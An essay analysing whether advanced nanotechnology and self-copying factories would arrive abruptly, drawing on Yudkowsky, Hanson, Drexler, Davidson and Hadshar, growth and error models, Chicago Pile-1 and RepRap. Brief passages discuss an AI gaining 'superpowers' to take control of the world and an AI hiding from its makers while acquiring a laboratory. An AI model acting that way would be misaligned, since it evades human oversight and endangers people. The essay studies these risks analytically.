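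Yudkowsky replied that computers were a counterexample. A typical computer does most of its work on its own general-purpose chips, even though specialised hardware can do many calculations faster and sending data is very cheap. He also thought nanotechnology would be unusually easy to automate, because engineers would design every part of the system and no people would move around inside it. The huge number of operations would give them a strong reason to automate it. Hanson answered that automation need not make production local, since different groups could automate different steps and ship the parts to one another.

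Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that automation would probably increase gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing. People would supervise larger and larger systems, and some systems would eventually run without them. But he pointed out that replacing one worker brings only a small gain while others remain, because the system can't run at full speed until the last one is replaced. Automation could therefore rise steadily for decades and output could still jump near the end.

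Growth rates raise a further difficulty for Hanson, because a self-sufficient factory's low initial productivity hardly matters if it can keep growing fast enough. Suppose the factory starts out a thousand times less productive than a specialised industry that doubles every 15 years, roughly the rate he gives for the world economy. If the factory doubles every day, it catches up in about ten days. But this assumes that only the isolated group has the fast machines. Hanson would reply that small groups that trade are becoming more capable too, and that a firm with both the machines and suppliers should grow faster than one with only the machines.

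So his argument counts mainly against a jump in quantity inside one small group, and less against a jump across a whole trading economy. Hanson makes this point in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* about the most radical of five cases, in which a local plant copies itself in much less than a year. The first group to achieve this could gain a "large and sudden" cost advantage. Its size depends on how cheap production was just before, while its suddenness depends on the copying time, the group's lead over its rivals and whether it has product designs that use the lower costs. A factory that makes goods for $1 a kilogram might overwhelm rivals who still pay $1,000, but if they already pay $2, it is useful without being overwhelming.

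### Twenty-five countries

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on nanotechnology describes a race in which a hundred groups are working on self-replicating machines and one succeeds a week before the rest. He points out that even if the winners' machines copied themselves quickly, the winners would have a great many copying machines and no new weapons, unless they had also done a lot of separate design work. A week's lead might therefore not be enough to take over the world.

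Self-replication could also arrive in stages. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% or 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. Yudkowsky imagines 25 countries racing through these stages, sharing some results and keeping others secret, with no country suddenly gaining self-replication alone. By the time one country has machines that make themselves entirely from prepared feedstock, others are building some of the same machines on assembly lines. When the leader's machines can replicate using raw materials from their surroundings, many rivals have machines that replicate from feedstock. Throughout, the countries' nuclear missiles still deter anyone with crude nanotechnology from attacking.

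In this scenario every country's output can grow very quickly, so there may well be a jump in quantity, but no country makes that jump alone. Surprise is also unlikely, because the leading countries understand roughly what their rivals are doing.

Yudkowsky doubts his own conclusion that "the world is safe", and puts a question mark in brackets after it. He warns that the story has many details and that any of them could be wrong. Countries might share less than he supposes, or the last 1% of the parts might affect growth more than all the earlier improvements. Gradual progress could also be dangerous because rival governments could see it coming and act before anyone had finished. If American intelligence expected Russia to have self-replicating machines within a year, and Russia expected the same of America, he isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would hold.

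### A long and visible approach

Snodin also expects that work on advanced nanotechnology would typically be extremely obvious to outsiders for many years beforehand, with well-known private companies and a lot of university research, much like the AI field in 2022. Snodin thinks a huge secret programme is very unlikely, and that even if there were one, informed people would probably notice that the relevant academics had stopped publishing. Phoenix, as the previous section described, doubted that this sign would appear.

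Snodin's reasons are mostly about engineering. Progress over the previous 35 years had been slow, covering perhaps 10% of the distance to APM by Snodin's rough guess. The first few steps also seem to have few commercial uses, which gives companies little reason to fund them. If advanced nanotechnology is possible, Snodin's median date for its arrival is about 2110, which Snodin calls "very made up". Even that date assumes that progress speeds up, since the remaining 90% would take more than three centuries at the pace of those 35 years.

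This is a reason to expect that the public would see advanced nanotechnology coming, but output could still jump at the end of development. A long warning would help governments prepare only if they understood how little time might pass between the last laboratory result and large-scale production.

Snodin acknowledges three ways this picture could be wrong. Technical progress might be far easier than it looks, most likely because work with scanning probes advances unexpectedly fast. AI that falls short of transforming the world might still greatly accelerate the relevant research. Or transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might accelerate technology of every kind.

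These exceptions matter more for early arrival dates than for late ones. Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040, without transformative AI coming first, at only 1 to 2%. But if it does arrive that soon, progress must have been surprisingly fast, because a steady 30-year build-up would not be finished by then. Snodin's long period of warning is therefore least likely in the futures where people have the least time to prepare.

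## The view that AI will set the pace

Two of Snodin's three exceptions involve AI, and some writers think these two describe the most likely way for advanced nanotechnology to arrive. These writers can accept that the chemistry is slow and difficult for people. But if AI systems did most of the research, stages that would have taken decades might take a few years, and a sudden arrival of such AI could make nanotechnology arrive suddenly too.

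Some forecasts have very short timelines. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" into the process. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a milder speed-up, in which a century of progress takes a decade. If all research became ten times faster today, Snodin's median date of 2110 would move to about 2035. This calculation assumes that laboratory work speeds up as much as everything else, and most of the disagreement is about whether it would.

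### A designer that thinks faster

In 2008, Yudkowsky accepted gradual progress mainly because of the amount of design work involved, but he later put much more weight on the possibility that an AI could do this work. In his later scenario, a superintelligent system (one far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) designs biological molecules that existing laboratories can make. The rest of the scenario roughly follows Drexler's soft path, with an AI in place of several generations of researchers.

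Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their reasons in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre across, and they can double in number in less than a day. Evolution produced them through small changes to what already existed, which often leads to poor designs. In giraffes, for example, the nerve that connects the brain to the throat runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart, and back up. An engineer could start from scratch and use stronger materials than protein, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much smarter designer to improve on cells considerably.

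They also expect superintelligent machines to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, even on existing hardware. At that speed, a year of human thought would take about 53 minutes. They accept that the AI would have to run physical experiments, but think these "probably would not be much hindrance".

Algae and bacteria show that fast self-copying is possible, but they are not evidence of how long it would take to invent a new kind of self-copying factory. A short timetable therefore depends almost entirely on the claim about experiments.

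*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes technology research as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. Others include strategy and hacking. An AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because one that was very good at AI research could use that skill to build the others. So a system with no special skill in chemistry might soon acquire it, though it would still have to wait for physical steps such as growing a sample.

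### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) estimate how quickly physical production could grow once AI can do people's thinking for them. They describe three stages, the last of which is nanotechnology.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones while an AI watches them, advises them and reorganises the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could become about twice as productive and that better-run organisations could raise output another threefold. The number of manual workers might also double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output. This rise happens only once, so the stage has no doubling time.

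In the second stage, robots replace the workers in factories and build more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in about six years. Davidson and Hadshar think that with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour, doubling might take about one year, though they write "a few years" at the end of one appendix. They reach the one-year estimate in two ways.

- US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If everything they made were more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Robots could work around the clock, and better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four.
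- A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 of work, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots, and building them fast, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Saving the cost of human planners and managers then brings it back to about a year.

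Davidson and Hadshar trust the first method more. Both methods measure output in money, though, and that output may include goods that don't help build the next factory. American manufacturers make a great deal of food, fuel and medicine, and the plants that make these goods couldn't easily switch to making machine tools.

The doubling time would then shrink as manufacturers gained experience and robots became cheaper to make. Using figures from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of robots would have to double between one and five times for its growth rate to double. They also estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10^14 humanoid robots if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. People have built fewer than 100,000 so far, which leaves room for a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings.

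The table shows the results of these assumptions if the first doubling takes one year. The last column gives the total time all 30 doublings would take.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Doubling time at the end | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 10 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 years |
| 1 | Less than a second | 2 years |

The method gives an impossible result in the bottom row, since nobody could double the world's robots in less than a second. But the middle row shows how a smooth process can end abruptly, much as in Hall's Zeno's Factory. The first 15 doublings take almost six years, and the last 15 take a little over nine weeks.

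Davidson and Hadshar check the top speed against living things. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a complex economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Rat populations take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit. They expect manufacturers to approach it by building ever smaller and faster machines, which eventually leads to the third stage, nanotechnology.

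If events followed this order, nanotechnology might not produce a sudden jump in quantity. Factories would already be doubling every few months or weeks when it arrived, so the nanofactory would continue a very fast trend. However, Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might quickly develop advanced nanotechnology before any such industrial growth. That possibility is close to Yudkowsky's scenario, and their estimates don't help much in judging it.

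Davidson and Hadshar are clearer about why physical growth would lag behind growth in intelligence. Physical growth would start later because physical tasks are more varied, and because companies have far more records of office work than of people using their hands. It would also be slower. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take one to four years to double. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot would need years to build a million of them.

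Epoch AI is more sceptical about the last stage and calls the fruit-fly comparison weak evidence. It thinks AI may well improve very quickly once it can do all of AI research, but says that almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies would be for such an AI to develop. It suggests defining the technology precisely, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and estimating how long they would need. Epoch AI could name only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. Nobody has published a similar estimate for a nanofactory. Forecasts of a year or two therefore depend on an argument about nanotechnology that has barely been studied, although the argument about AI has been studied well.

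### Which delays can more thinking remove?

Yudkowsky used to call the machines in his scenario "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase he seems to have invented. It prompted sceptics to ask how far anyone had got with building things out of diamond. He has since tried "covalently bonded" bacteria, but this doesn't help much, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. He means that strong bonds would hold the machines together where proteins rely on weak attractions. But a tool also has to let go of what it carries, which becomes harder as the bond gets stronger.

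The Nanofactory Collaboration's work was almost entirely theoretical, and only one team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried the experiments. The team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of its surface. Much of the trouble came from the microscope's tip. When a tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can usually restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and move it back. The team eventually switched to silicon and got much better results.

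An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would still have had to wait for each repair. But it might have realised that the team should start with silicon, which would have saved most of the ten months. So faster thinking can save laboratory time even when it can't make the experiments run faster.

How much time AI can save depends partly on simulation. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons but can't solve them exactly for anything large. When the number of atoms doubles, the usual approximation, density functional theory, takes roughly eight times as long, and the standard high-accuracy method takes about 128 times as long. With a thousand times more computing power, chemists could simulate ten times as many atoms using density functional theory, but fewer than three times as many using the high-accuracy method.

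The method that needs less computation can also be wrong about the details that matter. Researchers in the Nanofactory Collaboration simulated a tool tipped with germanium that was supposed to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. It worked in one run out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation, it worked every time. Without an experiment it is hard to know which result to trust, and an AI that learned chemistry from such simulations would have the same problem.

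*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, a 2023 essay, applies this objection to superintelligence. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for non-biological nanomachines. An AI would need good laboratories to build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. The essay concludes that people who wanted to delay the technology could probably do so for years, because unrelated experiments wouldn't supply the missing facts.

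Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out AI solving protein folding. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict how a protein folds. AlphaFold 2, a much more limited system from Google DeepMind, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins specially chosen to be easy, so AlphaFold 2 did more than his argument required.

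This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a problem is beyond AI because the full physics is too hard to calculate. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and mechanosynthesis has no comparable collection. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that AI can find patterns people miss in a large body of data, but much weaker evidence that it can succeed with hardly any data.

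Other replies to the essay concern how accurate a design has to be. One commenter pointed out that AlphaFold still makes errors and errors accumulate in a long design. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of working, the whole sequence works 37% of the time. But engineers rarely need every detail to be right. They build bridges stronger than necessary, and can design a circuit without simulating the electrons in each transistor, because somebody has already measured how transistors behave. An AI could likewise choose parts that are easy to predict and include ways to correct mistakes. It would need detailed simulations and experiments mostly for a small set of basic parts. Someone would still have to make and test those parts, but that is much less work than testing every possible machine.

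Suppose people would need 60 years to develop a nanofactory, with 48 years spent thinking and 12 spent waiting for samples, equipment and measurements. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would cut the thinking time to less than two days, but the project would still take 12 years. To finish sooner, the AI would have to reduce the waiting. If it chose its experiments so well that it needed only a third as many, and ran four at a time, the waiting would fall to one year.

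An AI can't develop every generation of tools at once, however. If there were six generations, and each took at least three months to make and test, development would take at least 18 months no matter how clever the AI was. Nobody knows how many generations there would be or how long each would take. Cotra's year or two is possible if there are few generations and each is quick.

The AI would also need a laboratory. Sceptics expect an automated one to take more than a few years to build, partly because it would have to be built without nanotechnology. People who expect faster progress imagine millions of AI systems directing human technicians at every step, with a whole country's cooperation, and think a laboratory could be ready within a year or two. Such a short timetable is more believable for an AI with open government support than for one hiding from its makers, which would have to avoid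 attracting attention every time it ordered equipment.

More thinking could also change what gets built first. A diamond factory might be the best design but a poor one to start with. Some people who think AI would probably succeed expect it to use another material, because one that is good enough could need far less research. This makes Moriarty's difficulties with diamond less decisive, although any new material would bring its own laboratory problems.

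### Drexler's forecasts, old and new

Drexler (2024) argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that deep learning has removed one of the main obstacles to advanced nanotechnology, the difficulty of designing proteins. Protein design was his proposed starting point, but it proved very difficult for about 40 years. He also writes that the chain of developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices after the first protein systems. He expects that design will once more be the bottleneck and that "AI will again set the pace".

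He gives no date, and he doesn't think nanotechnology is the main reason to expect great change, because AI is already likely to bring better robots, more production and automated research, with broadly similar effects. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective written about two years after he began the series, he again puts atomically precise manufacturing in the longer term, calling it physically realistic but "outside current credibility". He also expects AI to get around many bottlenecks that now seem fixed, often by replacing a whole process instead of speeding up one part of it. For example, a laboratory could design its experiments around robots from the start.

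Drexler's caution about dates may come partly from experience. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that Drexler predicted in 1995 that complete molecular assemblers would exist by 2026. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. Both men underestimated how long human researchers would take, and neither had much evidence about how much AI could help those researchers.

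The sceptics' forecasts have also aged, mostly because they expected too little. Some sceptics writing in 2023 expected AI to help over the next decade mainly with coding, paperwork, faster calculations and the analysis of microscope images. By the end of 2026, AI agents could carry out long research projects with little help, so these forecasts now look much too low for design and analysis, though they have held up better for preparing samples and maintaining equipment. The sceptics' description of diamond mechanosynthesis as a nearly dead field is also out of date. *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, a mailing-list discussion, quotes a 2026 paper that reports controlled mechanosynthesis of carbon structures.

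### If nanotechnology came first

An AI would need a great deal of computing power to develop nanotechnology through simulation, and the easiest way to get that much might be nanotechnology itself. One commenter on *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* called this a vicious circle. But if people developed nanotechnology first, they could build enormously powerful computers, and AI might then advance very abruptly.

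Yudkowsky described such a case in his 2008 essay. In it, several countries already have mature nanotechnology and are racing to produce emulated researchers, computer simulations of human brains that can do scientific work. One country succeeds a day before the others. Its emulations are healthy enough to start fixing their own remaining problems, while its rivals' emulations still have seizures and memory faults.

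The computers are so powerful that the emulations start out thinking 10,000 times faster than people. After an hour, they have had about a year to work, and they raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them more than ten years, and they reach a million times. If they stayed at that speed for the remaining 22 hours, they would get about 2,500 more years of thinking before their rivals had a working emulation.

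The same lead would be almost useless with slow computers. Yudkowsky considers emulations that run at a hundredth of human speed, as they might if they arrived before nanotechnology. A day's lead would give them about 14 minutes of thinking time.

Hanson asked whether the scenario depended on one country producing everything for itself very quickly. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of computing power already available mattered more. He thought a cubic metre of nanoscale computers, using about a megawatt of electricity, might run more emulated researchers than there are people in a living research team, so the country wouldn't need to build a new industry during its one-day lead.

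The delays of laboratory research would slow emulations less when they improve their own software, because they can test many of the changes on the computers they already have, with no samples to prepare or surfaces to clean. They would still need to find improvements, and a thousand years of thought might yield only a few if the remaining problems were very hard. Their owners could also publish each advance, which would keep the countries closer in capability, but they would have to trust their rivals not to keep their own advances secret.

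Yudkowsky thought that with computers so powerful, somebody would probably build an AI by brute force before anyone had emulated a brain, without understanding the AI well enough to make it safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make AI safer.

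AI has since advanced much further than nanotechnology, using chips from conventional factories, so the order Yudkowsky described in 2008 now looks unlikely. Even if nanotechnology comes second, it could still affect AI. Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to feed back into AI by rapidly increasing the supply of energy and computing power. If a shortage of chips or electricity had slowed AI progress, the first nanofactories that could produce either in bulk might speed it up again, and the AI could then help design better nanofactories.

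## Whether self-replication is a threshold or a matter of degree

Hall expected early nanofactories to break down before they could copy themselves, while Phoenix's schedule has them copying for 40 days without a serious fault. The two could be describing the same design a few years apart, because a small gain in reliability can be enough to turn a shrinking population of machines into a growing one.

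The idea of a threshold for self-copying machines is older than nanotechnology. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced more complicated ones over many generations. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a "critical size" can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves, and the process can become "explosive". He thought the smallest machine above the critical size would need millions of simple parts, though he admitted he had no good estimate. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved mathematically that descendants usually lose some of their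 parent's ability to reproduce, and that such a threshold exists.

Von Neumann's threshold is the point at which a machine can build another as good as itself. A machine past that threshold might still fail to multiply because it wears out too soon, waits too long for parts or makes too many mistakes.

### Copies per machine

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of working copies that a machine completes before it fails. If R is 0.5, a hundred seed machines make 50 copies, which make 25 more, then about 12, until the line dies out. The average number of machines per seed, counting the seed itself, is

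1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the machines multiply until they run short of materials, energy or space.

The engineering difference between these cases can be very small. Suppose a machine has a fixed chance, p, of finishing each copy it starts, and otherwise breaks down for good. The average number of copies it makes, R, is then p / (1 − p), which passes 1 when p passes 50%.

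| Chance of finishing each copy | R | Average number of machines from one seed |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 47.4% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 49.7% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Above 50% | Above 1 | No limit until resources run out |

Raising the chance from 33% to 47% adds eight machines. The next two percentage points or so add 90, and a further fraction of a point removes the limit. The engineers might have made steady progress throughout.

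But growth is slow just past the threshold. In this model, the number of machines multiplies by 2p in each copying cycle. With the three-hour cycle that Phoenix assumed, the 60 doublings from one fabricator to a kilogram would take nearly nine months if p were 51%, about eight weeks at 55% and about eight days at 99%. Freitas and Merkle recommend at least 99% for even the earliest systems. That is far past the threshold, and the first machine to cross it might be much worse.

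Luck also matters while there are only a few machines. At 55%, a single seed's line dies out about 82% of the time. Starting with ten seeds cuts the chance of losing every line to about 13%. A laboratory with only one machine could therefore cross the threshold and not realise it, because the machine failed.

### Making a larger share of the parts

A factory might make most of its own parts and buy the rest. Engineers call the share it can make its closure. If a factory makes a share c of its parts, measured by purchase price, and those parts are practically free to make, each new factory requires outside spending of only 1 − c times the full price. A given budget then buys 1 / (1 − c) times as many factories, which is ten times as many at 90% closure and 100 times as many at 99%.

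Freitas and Merkle cite a similar calculation for making solar cells on the Moon, where 96% closure would cut the material shipped from Earth by a factor of 25. Engineers sometimes call the items a system can't make for itself "vitamin parts", because the human body can't make its own vitamin C. Microchips are a typical example, since they are light and easy to ship but very hard to make.

The formula looks the same as the one for R, but it describes a different kind of threshold. A factory with 50% closure can multiply without limit if someone keeps supplying the other half, but it can grow only as fast as its slowest supply allows.

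A factory might be able to copy itself every day but need to buy one chip for each copy. If the only supplier can ship 10,000 chips a day, it can meet demand for two weeks, starting from one factory. After that, the number of factories grows by only 10,000 a day, however fast they can work. If the supplier doubles its output every two years, the number of factories will eventually double every two years too. That growth is still exponential, but it is too slow for a takeoff within weeks.

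If the factories then become able to make the chip, their doubling time could fall from two years to one day. The last 1% of the parts might therefore affect growth more than the first 99%, as Yudkowsky feared in his story of 25 racing countries. The owners could also avoid the limit for a while by stockpiling chips. A billion would be enough for nearly 30 doublings, and by then the factories might have done everything their owners wanted.

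Filling the last gaps in what a factory can make for itself can be very difficult. A NASA study, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), considered how engineers could identify every job a self-copying factory on the Moon would have to do. Freitas (1981) proposed growing such a factory from a 100-ton "seed". Freitas and Merkle explain that the NASA team asked whether the factory could make every kind of part, whether it could make enough of each, and whether it could make them fast enough. If it fails any of these tests, engineers must add another machine, which needs parts of its own and can create new gaps.

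People can also easily count the wrong things when they measure closure. Freitas and Merkle note that Henry Ford's River Rouge plant made nearly every part of a car, starting from ore, coal and rubber that Ford's own mines and plantations supplied. The plant achieved closure in making cars, but to copy itself it would also have needed to make its furnaces, presses, cranes and railway.

Self-replication might be easier for nanofactories, because one basic process could make almost everything in them. Freitas and Merkle compare a molecular arm designed by Drexler with a chip-making machine that weighs 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. At one chip a minute, the machine would take 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. The arm has about four million atoms in some 50 parts, and at a million atoms a second it could place that many in four seconds.

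Four seconds is much too short for a complete machine, though. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, points out that the arm has no base, gripper, working tip or motors. He estimates that a simple system with these parts and a controller would contain at least ten million atoms, and he allows 10,000 small movements to place each load and fetch the next. At a million movements a second, the system would copy itself in about 28 hours.

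Hall counts a system as self-replicating if something inside it can make each type of machine it contains, even if no single machine can copy itself. Raw materials, power and instructions can all come from outside. Drexler's 1992 nanofactory design fits this definition because its specialised devices might together make another factory, though none can copy itself individually.

Specialised machines can also speed up growth. A machine with two general-purpose arms builds twice as fast as one with a single arm, but if it is also twice as complicated, it takes just as long to copy. Simple devices that each do one job very quickly avoid this problem. On deliberately extreme assumptions, Hall calculates that a system of about a hundred such devices could copy itself in two milliseconds. But the system must be able to make all hundred types of device, so the fastest-growing design may also be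 the hardest to complete.

### Errors

For a machine that builds molecule by molecule, the chance of finishing a working copy depends on how often an operation goes wrong. If a copy takes N operations, each with error rate e, and a single error ruins it, the share of good copies is

(1 − e)^N ≈ exp(−N × e)

The table applies this to a copy that takes a billion operations to build. The last column assumes the worst case, in which an error wrecks both the copy and the machine building it.

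| Error rate per operation | Good copies | R in the harshest case |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 0.005% | 0.00005 |
| 10^-9 | 37% | 0.6 |
| 10^-10 | 90% | 9.5 |

Cutting the error rate a hundredfold takes the machines from almost never copying themselves to making nine or ten copies each. The threshold is about seven errors in ten billion operations. A laboratory would have to carry out billions of operations to measure a rate that low.

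Drexler's designs would be well past this point. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that stiff arms could keep errors to one in a trillion operations, which would make 99.9% of the copies perfect. He also argued that small inaccuracies wouldn't build up over the generations, because a bond either forms in the right place or doesn't. An ordinary machine tool that is slightly misaligned makes slightly inaccurate parts, and a copy built from them may be worse still. If Drexler is right, molecular machines avoid this gradual decline, though they can still fail outright.

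The harshest case is also too pessimistic if an error ruins only the copy, because the machine can then discard it and try again. A machine that lasts for ten attempts needs a success rate of just over 10% to keep R above 1. But a machine that lasts for a thousand attempts can tolerate only about ten times the error rate per step of one that lasts for two, and it might spend most of its life making defective copies.

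Checking the parts before assembling them helps far more. Suppose the machine divides the billion operations among 1,000 parts, each needing a million, and discards any faulty part. At an error rate of 10^-8, which would ruin practically every copy without the checks, 99% of the parts are good, so the machine has to make only about 1% more to replace the rest. At 10^-7 it makes about 10% more, and at 10^-6 it makes 2.7 times as many. With the checks, error rates that would have prevented copying make it somewhat slower and use more material.

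Testing the parts softens the threshold without removing it. At an error rate of 10^-5, only about one part in 22,000 is good, which is too few for the machine to copy itself in practice. The tests must also be reliable. If they miss one faulty part in a hundred, about 10% of the copies made at an error rate of 10^-8 will still contain a bad part. The machine must also join the parts correctly and copy the testing equipment.

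Engineers can also design a system to keep working with some parts broken. Von Neumann observed that the computers of his time stopped at a single error so that an engineer could find it, while organisms carry on despite many errors. He thought organisms could do this because their parts are fairly independent and can reorganise themselves. Freitas and Merkle write that if self-copying machines each work alone, a failure usually stops only one machine, but a factory needs some way to bypass a broken section.

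### Chicago Pile-1

Physicists crossed a threshold of this kind on 2 December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team had stacked layers of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago to build the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes, so it is the counterpart of R. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so adding layers raises k.

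Below k = 1, the pile multiplies the few neutrons that uranium releases naturally, but only by a limited amount. Each night during construction, the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, then measured its radioactivity. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) records the results, along with an index that would fall to zero at the critical point. Fermi calculated the index by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil reading.

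| Layers | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Fermi's index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The index in the table falls steadily, although the foil reading nearly triples over the last three layers, which looks like the start of an explosion. Fermi could extend the index's curve and see that it would reach zero at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed.

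The measurements mattered because the earlier calculations were wrong. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, that the pile reached its critical size at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The first readings also gave an imperfect forecast, since a straight line through the figures for layers 15 and 25 reaches zero near layer 48, several layers too early. The forecast became accurate as the pile approached the threshold, when the team most needed it.

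Yudkowsky has used the nuclear pile for years to argue about AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he used it to answer Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected somewhat weaker systems to change the world before very powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky wrote that there had been an almost critical pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one. He pointed out that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to enormously different results, so a precursor that is nearly as good need not have nearly as much effect.

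That is correct, and it counts against expecting the output of self-copying machines to grow smoothly just because their design improves smoothly. But the pile is not evidence that the people doing the work would be surprised. One commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the same case, observed that Fermi had a powerful theory and used it to make a precise forecast. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also credits the safe result to Fermi's understanding, since the pile had very little of the safety equipment that would now be considered normal.

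The first critical reaction was also fairly slow. The neutron intensity doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, and the pile's power reached about half a watt. Fermi recalled, in an account on the Nuclear Museum website, that "no fuses burned, no lights flashed". Ten days later, the team ran the pile at about 200 watts, but radiation around the building kept them from going higher.

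The reaction grew slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons came from the decay of the fragments after an atom split, rather than from the split itself. At k = 1.0006, the reaction couldn't sustain itself without these delayed neutrons, so their delay limited how fast it could grow. If k had been about 0.65% above 1, the immediate neutrons would have been enough, and the reaction could have grown too fast for anyone to control.

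A self-copying factory that depends on one slow supplier would behave similarly. It could start to multiply at the rate the supplier delivered parts, then speed up enormously once it made the last part itself. Its builders might take the slow growth after the first threshold as a sign that no sudden acceleration was coming.

The comparison with Fermi's reactor is imperfect because its neutrons didn't add uranium to it, and k stayed the same until someone moved a control rod. Engineers could use the first few copies of a fabricator to find its faults and raise R, so growth might accelerate soon after it began. Their theory would also be poorer than Fermi's, because he was dealing with one repeated process, while a nanofactory would have many kinds of machine that could fail in different ways.

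### Printers that print printers

RepRap is a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and others at the University of Bath designed to make many of its own parts. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) describe how people were to supply the other parts and assemble the copies. They compare this arrangement to the one between clover and bees, since the printer gets help reproducing and its owner gets a machine that also makes useful things.

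The printer's closure depends heavily on which parts one counts. It made 48% of its parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13% including them. Some owners replaced the ball bearings with plain ones, which raised the 48% to 57%. Sells (2009), in *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, thought that design changes could soon bring the share to 67%, and that three new printing heads could eventually bring it to 94%. The RepRap project later put the figure at 70% on its website, but noted that even future versions wouldn't make their own electronic chips.

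These percentages are based on the number of parts, so they can't be used directly in the formula for outside spending. A plastic bracket and a motor each count as one part, but the motor costs far more.

At the start of 2008, there were four RepRaps. Two and a half years later, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related machines, which means the number had doubled about every three months. More than half of the first design's parts came from ordinary shops, so partial closure didn't prevent exponential growth. However, nobody knows how many of the 4,500 were true copies, because several companies and many hobbyists made the parts by other means.

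The printers themselves could have multiplied much faster. The plastic parts for the first version took about 80 hours to print. If every machine had printed a new set every 80 hours, and people had assembled each set immediately, four printers would have become 4,500 in less than five weeks.

Reliability doesn't explain the difference. The second version typically ran for several hundred hours before failing, long enough to print at least three sets of its parts. Errors didn't build up over generations either, because the owner could measure a new printer with callipers and adjust it until it was as accurate as its parent. By these measures, R could have been well above 1.

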